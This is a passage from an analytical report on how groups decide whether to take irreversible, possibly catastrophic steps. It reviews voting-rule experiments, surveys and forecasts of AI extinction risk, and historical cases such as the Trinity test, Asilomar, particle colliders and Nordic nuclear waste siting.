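| Unanimity | 38.3% (34.0%) | 10.0% (6.3%) |
| Majority with a veto | 12.7% (9.9%) | 13.3% (6.3%) |

The strong-warning jars model a launch better, because most safety tests find no problem whether or not the design is sound, and one real warning may be enough to show that it is unsound. Simple majority rule did worst with these jars, since a member with decisive evidence could not stop the others. Majority rule with a veto did well in both settings.

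Under unanimity with weak warnings, students who saw a red ball blocked blue 47% of the time, twice the 23% that theory predicts. About a third of them always blocked it, and two-fifths never did. As a result, groups almost never chose blue when most of their balls were red, compared with a predicted 10% to 20% of the time. Nearly all their mistakes were refusals, so they must have rejected roughly three-quarters of the proposals they should have accepted. Feddersen and Pesendorfer had warned that strategic voters would let dangerous proposals through under unanimity, but in Bonn too many people voted honestly for that to happen often. When a step is irreversible, wrongly rejecting it is a much safer mistake than wrongly accepting it.

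A veto rule depends on people using the veto sparingly. In some sessions, Bouton and colleagues relabelled the buttons so that "abstain" was the mild objection and "red" was the veto. The rule was the same, but the new labels affected the results, apparently because some people simply press the button that matches the colour of their ball.

### When unanimity makes people more honest

Members of real committees often care how they personally voted. An adviser to a drug regulator, for example, may want to avoid blame for approving a drug that turns out to have severe side effects. In *A rationale for unanimity in committees*, Breitmoser and Valasek (2017) built such a motive into an experiment in which 186 people in Berlin played 50 games in groups of three. Each member received a private clue that was right 60% of the time, told the others "red" or "blue" (truthfully or not), and then voted.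 Everyone earned 35 or 40 cents if the group decided correctly. Anyone who voted red also got a bonus of 15 or 10 cents, whatever the group decided.

Under majority rule, a member can tell the others "blue", vote red to collect the bonus, and rely on the others' votes for the group to choose blue. Breitmoser and Valasek estimate that 20% to 26% of people did so. Under unanimity, this fails because a single red vote prevents the group from choosing blue, and the estimated share fell to about zero.

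With the larger bonus, 79% of participants with a red clue reported it truthfully under majority rule and 94% did under unanimity. When blue was the better choice, groups chose it 60% of the time under majority rule and 83% under unanimity. When red was better, the two rules did about equally well. According to Breitmoser and Valasek, this was the first experiment in which unanimity clearly beat majority rule.

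Groups that needed unanimity had up to three ballots to agree, which may have helped them communicate. If they still disagreed, the computer counted everyone as voting red, so the default was also the option that carried the bonus. The result therefore applies best to committees whose members are tempted to vote for waiting. Unanimity led these groups to make more good launches but did not reduce bad ones. Breitmoser and Valasek did not test the opposite case, in which members profit from supporting a launch and disagreement leads to waiting. That case is probably the more worrying one where a company has a new technology to sell.

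### Trials and overoptimism

*Collective Experimentation* (Freer, Martinelli and Wang, 2019) tested Strulovici's prediction that majorities abandon trials too early because people fear that later majorities will outvote them. Ninety-six students at George Mason University played 15 rounds in groups of three. A safe policy paid each member $17.50, while a risky one paid $25 to members it suited and $2.50 to the rest. Each member had a 50% chance of being suited, and those who were might learn it during two trial periods. A member who had received no good news after both periods had a 20% chance of being suited, so their expected payoff from the risky policy was $7.

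Half the students voted by simple majority before, between and after the trials. The other half had no vote between the trials. In theory, omitting that vote is ideal, because if only one of the three members hears good news in the first trial, the other two would want to stop even though the group as a whole would gain by continuing.

In practice, groups in that situation stopped only 33% of the time. They stopped more often, 41% of the time, when nobody had heard good news, although in theory they should then have continued. Simple majority rule did better than the supposedly optimal procedure. Compared with taking the safe policy from the start, groups using majority rule lost an average of 15 cents per group, while groups using the other procedure lost 72 cents. Neither did well, since perfect play under the optimal procedure would have gained each group about $2.37.

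In the final vote, about a quarter of the people who had heard no good news still voted for the risky policy, giving up $17.50 for something worth $7. Freer and colleagues attribute this to overoptimism. The vote between the trials helped by giving groups an extra chance to drop policies they might later have adopted by mistake. The theory doesn't include this benefit because it assumes that voters don't make mistakes. If people are as overoptimistic about launches, the extra chance to stop is a reason to schedule several votes before the irreversible step, any one of which can block it.

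### Who wants more information?

Before a group can learn from a test, it has to agree to run one. Figueroa, Guerra and Silva (2026), in *The Role of Information in Collective Decisions*, explain how people vote on whether to get information by comparing the disagreement they expect with and without it. Suppose a reform is equally likely to be worth 6 or −1 to Jane, and the status quo is worth 0. If Jane decided alone, she would adopt the reform, and learning its value first would be worth 0.5 to her because she could reject it if it was bad. In a group of three, the information is worth 3 to her if the other two would block the reform without it, but one of them would join her after learning that the reform was good for her. If the other two would pass the reform even when it was bad for her, the information is worth nothing to her.

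Figueroa and colleagues grouped each of 159 Colombian students with two computer players programmed to vote in their own interests. Students first stated what they would pay for information when the computer players had the same interests as they did. In three later rounds, when the computer players' interests might differ, students said whether they would still pay that amount. The students earned about $5.40 on average, or 7.5% of what they normally spent in a week.

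Eighty students faced choices in which information could change the policy they preferred. Disagreement without the information made them 42 percentage points more likely to buy it, and disagreement afterwards made them 16 to 20 points less likely to, much as the theory predicts. This helps to explain why some models of voting predict that groups experiment too much and others that they experiment too little. In Strulovici's model, voters all start with the same prospects and expect to disagree only later, which is when people have least reason to want information. Voters who already disagree about a launch, and expect a test to lead them to agree, should want testing more.

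The information could not change the other 79 students' own preferences, though it could still change the computer players' votes. Disagreement had no clear effect on these students' choices. Most of them also gave inconsistent answers in the first round, or put a price on information that was useless to them at that point. Voter E in the running example is in a similar position, since a test could change C's and D's votes but not E's. The experiment suggests that people in E's position may not notice how much they stand to gain from a test.

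The students disagreed with the computer players because their interests differed, and everyone knew the odds were even. Disputes about how likely a catastrophe is may work differently. Figueroa and colleagues also cite two less encouraging experiments from 2019. Ginzburg and Guerra found that groups with openly conflicting preferences were much more likely to vote against acquiring information, and Hudja found that groups experimented too little.

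### Advisers who sound certain

When risk estimates conflict, people may give most weight to whoever sounds surest. Researchers in Paris asked 61 engineering students to imagine that they might lose €1,000, and gave them descriptions of the risk from two imaginary experts. The students then stated how large a guaranteed loss would be just as bad.

| What the experts say about the risk | Equivalent certain loss |
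|---|---|
| Both say 10% | €146 |
| Both say it is somewhere from 0% to 20% | €221 |
| One says 0%, the other says 20% | €102 |

The average estimate is 10% in every row, but students feared the loss least when one expert ruled it out. They treated that split opinion like a known risk of about 6%, as if they gave 70% of the weight to the expert who said 0%. An expert who was certain of a loss also seemed to get extra weight.

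A second experiment with 63 students in Rotterdam gave weaker results. When the average risk was 10%, students again worried more if the experts were vague than if they disagreed, but they treated the disagreement much like an ordinary 10% risk. When the researchers asked directly for a best estimate, students showed a clear sign of giving the higher estimate extra weight only when one expert said 80% and the other 100%. They then answered 91% instead of 90%. The losses were imaginary, and the students received a fixed fee.

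*Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, by Gajdos and Vergnaud, describes earlier experiments that point in a different direction. In studies by Smithson with students and by Cabantous with professional actuaries, people disliked conflicting advice more than vague advice on which the advisers agreed. The two findings may be compatible if people dislike conflict in general but find it reassuring when one adviser says there is no danger. That would be a problem for a group considering a launch, because a member who wanted to go ahead could gain influence by claiming to be certain there was no danger. Geometric pooling has the same weakness to a greater degree.

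### Letting groups choose their own rule

Buchanan and Tullock argued that people choose a voting rule by weighing the harm others could do by outvoting them against the cost of reaching agreement. Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025), in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, tested this with 17 groups of five at an American university. In each of nine rounds, a group had to agree on a point on a grid. Every member started with $30 and lost money in proportion to the distance between the group's point and their own ideal point. The group also paid a fee for each vote that it counted. Before seeing anyone's ideal point, members voted on how many of the five would have to approve. On average they wanted:

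| Penalty per unit of distance | Votes cost $2 each | Votes cost $1 each | Votes cost $0.50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 2.18 | 2.49 | 2.78 |
| $0.25 | 2.16 | 2.53 | 3.06 |
| $0.50 | 2.31 | 2.66 | 3.66 |

People asked for more approvals when votes were cheap and the penalty for a bad outcome was high, as the theory predicts. But the penalty had much less effect when votes were expensive. No group ever chose to require unanimity.

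Hoffer and Niederjohn also report that groups earned more when they needed fewer approvals, but some of their figures look wrong. They list average group profits of $318 and $178.50 for two sets of groups that needed only one approval, although five people with $30 each could not have earned more than $150 in total. Most of their other figures also show higher profits when fewer approvals were needed, but this is partly because counting more votes costs more.

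A larger problem here is that groups could not postpone a decision and earned nothing if they failed to reach one. Because members' payments could not fall below zero, being outvoted was never worse than deadlock. In a launch decision, deadlock means waiting, whereas being outvoted could be fatal. The students' refusal to adopt unanimity is therefore weak evidence about whether people would want a veto over a catastrophic risk.

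### Losses that everyone shares

A catastrophic launch would hit every voter at once. Manghi and Di Cagno (2026), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, studied whether sharing a risk in this way affects how much people will pay for safety. They gave 91 people in Rome, mostly students, €20 each and a 5% chance of losing it all. The computer made a separate draw for each person in one condition and one draw for everyone in the session in the other. Participants stated the most they would pay to remove the risk to their own money, under a procedure that made it in their interest to answer honestly.

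Participants offered an average of €2.21 when the risk was theirs alone and €1.92 when everyone shared it, a drop of 13%. The expected loss was €1 in both cases. Free-riding can't explain the difference, because nobody could benefit from another person's payment. Manghi and Di Cagno suggest that a loss seems less severe when others suffer it too.

If this carries over to real catastrophes, people will undervalue protection against the risks that leave nobody unharmed to help. But losing €20 alongside other students is very different from a catastrophe, and the effect was only 29 cents. Manghi and Di Cagno also found that people said they would pay less to avoid nuclear war than to avoid a fatal illness (about €42,000 against €54,000 out of a hypothetical €100,000). This is weak evidence for the theory because people may think illness is more likely.

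In other experiments, people have had to pool money to prevent a shared loss. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues gave groups of six students €40 each and let them contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. If a group's fund fell short of €120, its members risked losing whatever they had kept. Five of ten groups reached the target when that risk was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none of ten when it was 10%. A student who paid an equal share of the target would keep €20. In a group that paid nothing, a student would keep an average of €4 at a risk of 90% and €36 at 10%. So it made sense for groups to give up at 10%, but half the groups facing a 90% risk missed the target even though reaching it would have left their members much better off on average.

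In a 2012 experiment, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg varied what players knew about the threshold, the total contribution needed to avoid a loss. Groups usually reached the threshold when they knew exactly where it was, even if they were unsure how large the loss would be. When they knew only a range, contributions fell sharply. The players contributed money and did not vote, but the finding suggests that uncertainty about where the threshold lies may undermine restraint more than uncertainty about the size of the loss.

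### From the laboratory to a launch

Nobody in these experiments could actually lose more than a few tens of euros or dollars. In Bonn, a wrong "launch" cost exactly as much as a wrong refusal, whereas in the running example it is 99 times as bad. Experimenters could easily reproduce that ratio with small sums, but not the fear of death, which might make people more careful or unwilling to think about the risk at all.

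Repeated play also makes these experiments harder to apply to irreversible decisions. Bouton and colleagues analysed only the second half of their rounds, to give people time to learn. Freer and colleagues' majority groups did 99 cents worse than the safe policy in their first five rounds and 40 cents better in their last five. A group deciding on its first irreversible launch is like players in round one, so the early rounds, which researchers tend to treat as practice, may be the better guide.

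The experimenters also usually announced the odds. Everyone in Bonn knew what was in the jars, so two students who had seen the same balls had no reason to disagree about which jar they came from. These experiments include almost no disputes like the one between A and E, who differ only in their risk beliefs, except between the imaginary experts in Paris and Rotterdam. Researchers could study such disputes by asking groups to decide about real events whose probabilities nobody knows, and recording each member's estimate before the vote.

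Irreversibility is much harder to reproduce. Freer and colleagues' experiment came closest, with a final vote that fixed the policy for the rest of the round, but the students then started a new round with new partners.

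## Surveys and forecasts: how far risk beliefs differ

Unlike the contents of the jars in the student experiments, the odds that a new technology will end in catastrophe are unknown. Researchers have repeatedly asked people to estimate those odds for AI, and the answers run from zero to near certainty, much further apart than A's 0.1% and E's 20% in the running example.

### AI researchers

In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked 1,321 of them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026).

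These answers reproduce the problem of the five voters. If all the researchers had a break-even probability of 10%, most would vote to launch, but their average risk belief would tell them to wait. With the 4.9% that Jones calculated for one standard set of values, the middle researcher would vote to wait by a tenth of a percentage point. (Jones's figure is for a risk of killing everyone, while the survey also counts disempowerment.)

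Small changes in the question can matter as much as this. In the 2022 round of the survey, the median estimate was 5% for catastrophe from AI in general, but 10% for catastrophe from humans failing to control AI. Nobody could consistently hold both beliefs, since the general risk includes the narrower one. But different researchers answered the two questions, and most people give round numbers, so a small difference in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

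Some researchers object to such questions altogether. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the survey because they misunderstand its methods. They ran it again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. Kauk was still using the 2023 answers a year later, although AI has advanced a great deal since researchers gave them.

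Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event began. At a private summit in February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100. People who expect disaster are more likely to attend such events or to make a career of preventing it.

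*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. They may be less worried because they haven't encountered the arguments, or they may have ignored the arguments because they were never worried. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations, so it does little to help a group decide which experts to defer to.

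Kauk also put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. These answers are not independent, because the models learned from overlapping material, which probably included the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Their agreement therefore gives a committee little evidence beyond what those people had already said.

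### Forecasters who argued for months

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on particular risks. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, participants first made forecasts alone, then debated with people of their own type, and then joined mixed groups and forecast again. They typically spent dozens of hours on this. Their final medians for the period to 2100 were:

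| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Individuals differed much more than the two groups did. Seven people put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero, and the middle 90% of the rest ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Because of those seven zeros, a geometric pool of all the estimates would also have been zero.

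Months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, hardly changed either side's views. Nobody can wait until 2100 to pay forecasters for correct predictions about extinction, so for the long-range questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. This encourages participants to take one another's arguments seriously, but it only indirectly tests whether their forecasts are right.

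To find the source of the dispute, the Forecasting Research Institute then brought together a smaller group of 22 people in April and May 2023 and gave them more time (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other, and they expected one of the best cruxes to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.

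This result is discouraging for groups that hope to settle a dispute with a test before launching. Kartik, Lee and Suen proved that each side should expect shared evidence to bring the other closer to its own view, but their theorem doesn't show by how much. The two sides were closer on a question that covered a longer period and more outcomes: whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement about this century may therefore be about how soon the danger will arrive, which matters to a group that can wait.

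The Forecasting Research Institute's September 2025 follow-up covered some shorter-range forecasts that can now be checked. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the progress AI went on to make on four benchmarks, and domain experts had given it 24.6%. Under Critch and Russell's rule, a group that began by weighting both camps equally would now give the experts 72% of the weight, which would raise the pooled risk of extinction from AI from 1.7% to 2.3%. Even this small increase assumes that people who foresaw faster progress are also better judges of its consequences.

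More recent forecasts treat the speed of progress as a separate question. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a standing panel of experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI, again meaning more than a tenth of humanity dead within five years. The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and gave these medians:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
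|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two experts who agree with every number in this table could still hold different beliefs about the risk if only one of them expects rapid progress. A group that asked them only for a single probability would not learn why they differed. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed over whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a tenth of humanity had died.

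To turn the table into one risk belief, a group also needs the probability of each scenario, and it would have to check what the published figures measure. The institute at first reported an earlier result as if experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance. In fact, the average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would judge in 2030 that progress had been rapid. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed out the error.

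### Percentages, odds and catastrophes of different sizes

In another of the institute's surveys, in 2023, the wording of the question greatly changed people's answers. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for the chance as "1 in" some number, the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. No two groups of experts in the tournament differed by nearly that much.

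It's hard to say whether answers given as percentages or as odds are closer to what people believe, or whether most people have a definite belief to report. People asked for a percentage tend to give whole numbers, and the smallest above zero is 1%. Odds make tiny probabilities easier to express, perhaps too easy. If a group's break-even probability is 1%, the format of the question could determine whether it launches.

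Surveys also use "catastrophe" for very different events. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 areas of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% even with rapid progress. The two results are compatible because a financial loss of $100 billion could count as catastrophic in the MIT study.

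The public is less worried than specialists about smaller disasters. The institute's 2026 survey also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the general public 35%. But when pollsters asked Americans in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, the average answer was 26%, far above the experts' 3%. A minority of very high answers pulled that average up, so it is misleading on its own. In an earlier survey, the same team offered verbal answers, and 66% of Americans called extinction from AI "not at all likely".

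### Public fears and preferred policies

Most public polls measure worry instead of probability. In late September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Another September poll, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), found that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. But in a survey of 3,008 registered voters that Jain (2026) presented in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, only 27% called extinction from AI likely.

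A voter who put the risk at 5% could reasonably say that she was concerned, that the risk was moderate and that extinction was unlikely, so the three polls could all reflect the same beliefs. None of them shows how many people put the risk above any particular break-even probability.

Most Americans want an AI policy somewhere between going ahead and stopping. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI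 down but not stop it.

Only 6% of the voters in Jain's survey named AI as one of their two most important issues, so it may not sway many votes. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. They may feel that nothing can be done about it, or they may not have meant "likely" very seriously.

Public opinion has also become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups saw the same three years of AI progress, so at least some of the difference probably comes from politics, or from whom people trust. It would be useful to know whether the gap would persist after a few days of informed discussion. The superforecasters and experts resisted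 changing their views, but they had thought about the subject for much longer than most poll respondents.

Americans' views of AI are not typical of everyone who would bear the risk. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November 2026, and in each one more Americans were negative than positive about AI. In a 2026 Ipsos poll of 32 countries, people in Europe and North America were more nervous about AI, while people in Asia and Latin America were more excited. A vote of everyone at risk might therefore be more likely to favor a launch than a vote of Americans alone. But excitement about AI products is weak evidence of risk beliefs, since people can like a current chatbot and still fear later systems.

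### How much risk people would accept

A preference for slowing down, like a vote to wait, could come from a high risk belief or a low break-even probability. People easily confuse the two, as some readers did with the Faust parameter. Aaronson introduced it in *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023 as the risk of existential catastrophe he would accept so that everybody could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers took his figure of 2% as an estimate of the danger. He corrected them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, where he separately estimated a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction.

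The two figures match by coincidence, and they do not put him exactly at his break-even point, because he thought AI was at least about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in a catastrophe. He therefore favoured going ahead with extreme caution. The Faust parameter leaves out that benefit because it counts only knowledge as the reward for taking the risk. Someone who also hoped that AI would prevent a nuclear war or cure their child's illness might accept a risk above 2%, and someone with little curiosity might accept none.

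Surveys on AI seldom, if ever, ask the public for a break-even probability. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) comes fairly close with three separate questions. Respondents use one slider, from 0% to 100%, for the chance that AI leads to human extinction in the next decade or two, and another, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", for the impact extinction would have. They then say whether to accelerate AI progress, keep its current rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. But a scale that ends at "catastrophic" can't measure how failure compares with success, so the answers don't reveal anyone's break-even probability.

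People's answers about policy don't reliably show how likely they think catastrophe is. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% of Americans were very concerned about human survival and 30% wanted to stop, so at least 8% were very concerned but did not choose to stop. Some of them may accept a large risk for a large benefit. Others may think that stopping would not remove the risk because China would carry on. A better survey could tell different respondents that the risk was 0.1%, 1% or 10%, describe the same benefits and alternative to everyone, and see where support for a launch fell below half.

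Such a survey could also test whether people have a special aversion to catastrophes. Suppose one policy is certain to kill ten people, and another has a 1% chance of killing a thousand and otherwise kills nobody. Both kill ten people on average, but a catastrophe-averse person prefers the first. A government that shared this attitude would demand a lower risk from a launch than expected deaths alone would justify. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2017), Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed the research and found more evidence against such an aversion than for it, although many people assume the public has it.

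One reason may be that people also care about fairness. If one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, exactly one dies. If each instead faces an independent 50% risk, the expected number of deaths is still one, but there is a 25% chance that both die and a 25% chance that neither does. Anyone who prefers the second arrangement because it shares the risk equally accepts a greater chance of the worst outcome. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that equalizing risks generally conflicts with avoiding catastrophes.

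Extinction is different because it would also prevent all future generations from being born. A person who is indifferent between ten certain deaths and a 1% chance of a thousand may be far from indifferent between 80 million certain deaths and a 1% chance of eight billion.

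## Case records: irreversible risks before modern AI

Past decisions show what institutions did about a risk, not just what people say about it in surveys. The best-documented ones range from choices made by a few physicists working in secret to referendums in small Swedish towns. Historians and reporters mostly wrote about these decisions because people had argued over them, so decisions that nobody questioned are largely missing.

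### The Trinity test

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley to discuss atomic bombs. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether an explosion might make the air so hot that its nitrogen nuclei fused, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, while Hans Bethe worked on the physics.

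The physicists differed on how likely ignition was, though it is hard to say by how much. Bethe told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he quickly found ignition incredibly unlikely and was completely certain by the time of the test that it would not happen. Compton seems to have been less sure. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that he had approved the test after putting the odds at slightly less than one in three million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* gives the figure from Buck's article as three in a million, which is nine times higher. Bethe replied that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that ignition was simply impossible. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known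 facts.

Only the project's leaders and the few officials above them could have stopped the test. Because the project was on a wartime timetable, the test would go ahead unless one of them objected. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that secrecy ruled out external review, and that scientists who wanted the bomb for their country had a motive to find it safe.

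Compton recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi slavery than to run a chance of ending mankind. If Buck's figure is right, Compton didn't count one in three million as such a chance, although with 2.3 billion people alive it meant about 770 expected deaths. Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so the comparison with Nazi rule no longer applied, and the acceptable risk should have been lower.

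The test took place on 16 July 1945 and the atmosphere did not ignite. A single success is almost no evidence about whether Compton's figure was sound. In 1979, two physicists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, provided a better reason to trust Bethe when they studied the question again and ruled out a spreading reaction in the air or the oceans.

Ord still doubts that the physicists managed the risk well. In 1954 their successors predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield 5 megatons, but it yielded three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. If experts could make that mistake with more time and knowledge, he argues, it is hard to put the chance of a serious error in 1942 below 1%. The comparison is a little unfair, because people forecasting a bomb's yield aim for the most likely figure and can miss in either direction,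 whereas the physicists who studied ignition deliberately exaggerated the danger and still found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it.

Three of them nevertheless ended an August 1946 report by calling further work "highly desirable". Häggström presents this as a doubt that the project's leaders disregarded when they went ahead with the test, but the test took place thirteen months before the report.

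The bomb's history also includes a majority vote. In March 1939 Teller, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard met in New York to decide whether to publish papers on the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi wanted to publish, lost by two to one and accepted the result. Ord cites this as an escape from the unilateralist's curse, but it was one only among the three of them. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris had not agreed to withhold its results and published them in March and April. A week after the second article, German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

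### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off the experiments it found most worrying, such as giving bacteria new toxins or adding DNA from tumour viruses. The request had no legal force, but researchers seem to have complied. The following February, about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next.

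Nobody had a usable estimate of the risk. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed Berg's letter but now thought the restrictions unnecessary, while others wanted to keep some experiments off limits. The conference sorted experiments by how dangerous they might be and matched each class with a level of containment, without trying to agree on a probability. Containment included using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The most dangerous experiments stayed on hold. Only a few participants voted against the final statement.

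This worked because containment offered an option besides launching and waiting. It made most mistakes reversible, so people with very different beliefs about the risk could accept the same plan. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the plan into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated.

At first, people living near the laboratories had no power to block experiments. That changed in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, when the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents to review them. After several months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work proceed under slightly stricter rules than the national ones. Its members were laypeople who could have refused, and they consented after studying the evidence. But this was only one city, and its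 educated university population made it a favourable place to try such a review.

The feared epidemics never happened. Some biologists concluded that the precautions had been excessive, but the general pause lasted only about seven months, so it would have been worthwhile even if the danger was small. The pause was also unusually easy to organise because few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and hardly anyone yet had money at stake.

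### Particle colliders

Before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started a new heavy-ion collider in 2000, a few people worried that it might produce a black hole or a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. The laboratory and the US Department of Energy were responsible for deciding whether to run the collider. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review the danger. They found the machine safe, largely because cosmic rays have struck the Moon at comparable energies for billions of years without destroying it.

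Another group of physicists calculated that the risk over the collider's lifetime was at most about one in 50 million. The physicist Adrian Kent later observed that, with six billion people alive, a risk of that size would mean an average of 120 deaths, which few regulators would accept from a laboratory. The true risk could have been far below this limit, but the group published this reassuringly small number before anyone had compared it with the level of risk the public would tolerate.

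Opponents' only way to try to block the machines was in court. Walter Wagner, a former radiation safety officer, sued over the Brookhaven collider and then, in March 2008, over the Large Hadron Collider, which the European laboratory CERN was about to start near Geneva. CERN switched it on that September, and later that month a judge in Hawaii dismissed the case because her court had no authority over the machine. In 2010 an appeals court added that the plaintiffs had shown no credible threat. The default was again to go ahead, and the courts never had to estimate the risk themselves.

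Both colliders have run for years without disaster. This is weak evidence of safety, since nobody would have survived a disaster to observe it. The same objection applies to cosmic rays hitting the Earth, which is why CERN's reviewers relied partly on the survival of dense stars elsewhere. Hansson's point that most of a small risk may come from expert error also applies here, as Ord and two colleagues argued in 2010. The reviewers guarded against such error by offering several arguments that did not share assumptions, which seems the right approach. But the reviewers were particle physicists, so an outsider could still wonder about errors that the whole field shared.

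### Nuclear waste in Finland and Sweden

A nuclear waste repository is a deep mine in which a country buries spent reactor fuel, intending to leave it there permanently. According to the Finnish Government's *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000* (2001), the developer, Posiva, said it could bring the fuel back to the surface. But the waste stays dangerous for longer than any government is likely to last, and people who discover a leak in the distant future may be unable to repair it.

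Finnish law forbids the national government to approve a nuclear facility unless the host municipality is in favour. Posiva proposed a site in Eurajoki, which already had two reactors. According to Posiva's *Selecting the Site*, the council agreed by 20 votes to 7 in January 2000, the government approved the plan in December 2000, and Parliament ratified it by 159 votes to 3 in May 2001. Posiva called the health effects infinitesimal even on its most pessimistic assessment, and the safety regulator found no reason to refuse. Approval did not commit the country to burying anything. Posiva still needed a construction licence, which it received in 2015, and then an operating licence. It had no right to compensation if the government refused.

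Eurajoki also had something to gain, because Posiva had agreed to pay for a new centre for elderly residents. Jalonen (2014) adds that people there were used to nuclear plants, trusted them and wanted the jobs.

Sweden took longer to reach a similar arrangement. In the early 1980s its nuclear waste developer, SKB, looked for the best rock and began drilling without consulting residents. At Kynnefjäll, on the west coast, residents guarded the roads day and night for almost twenty years, and SKB never drilled there. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Stakeholder involvement in Swedish nuclear waste management* (2007) describes how SKB changed its approach. In October 1992 the company wrote to all 286 Swedish municipalities asking for volunteers.

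A handful replied, and two, Storuman and Malå in the far north, let SKB carry out a study. Both then held referendums on whether to continue. In Storuman 71% voted against in 1995, and in Malå 54% did in 1997. SKB complained that 55% of Storuman's voters had made up their minds when they first heard of the plan, which it attributed to emotion. But many residents were asking why the north should take waste from reactors that were all in the south, a question outside the scope of a geological study.

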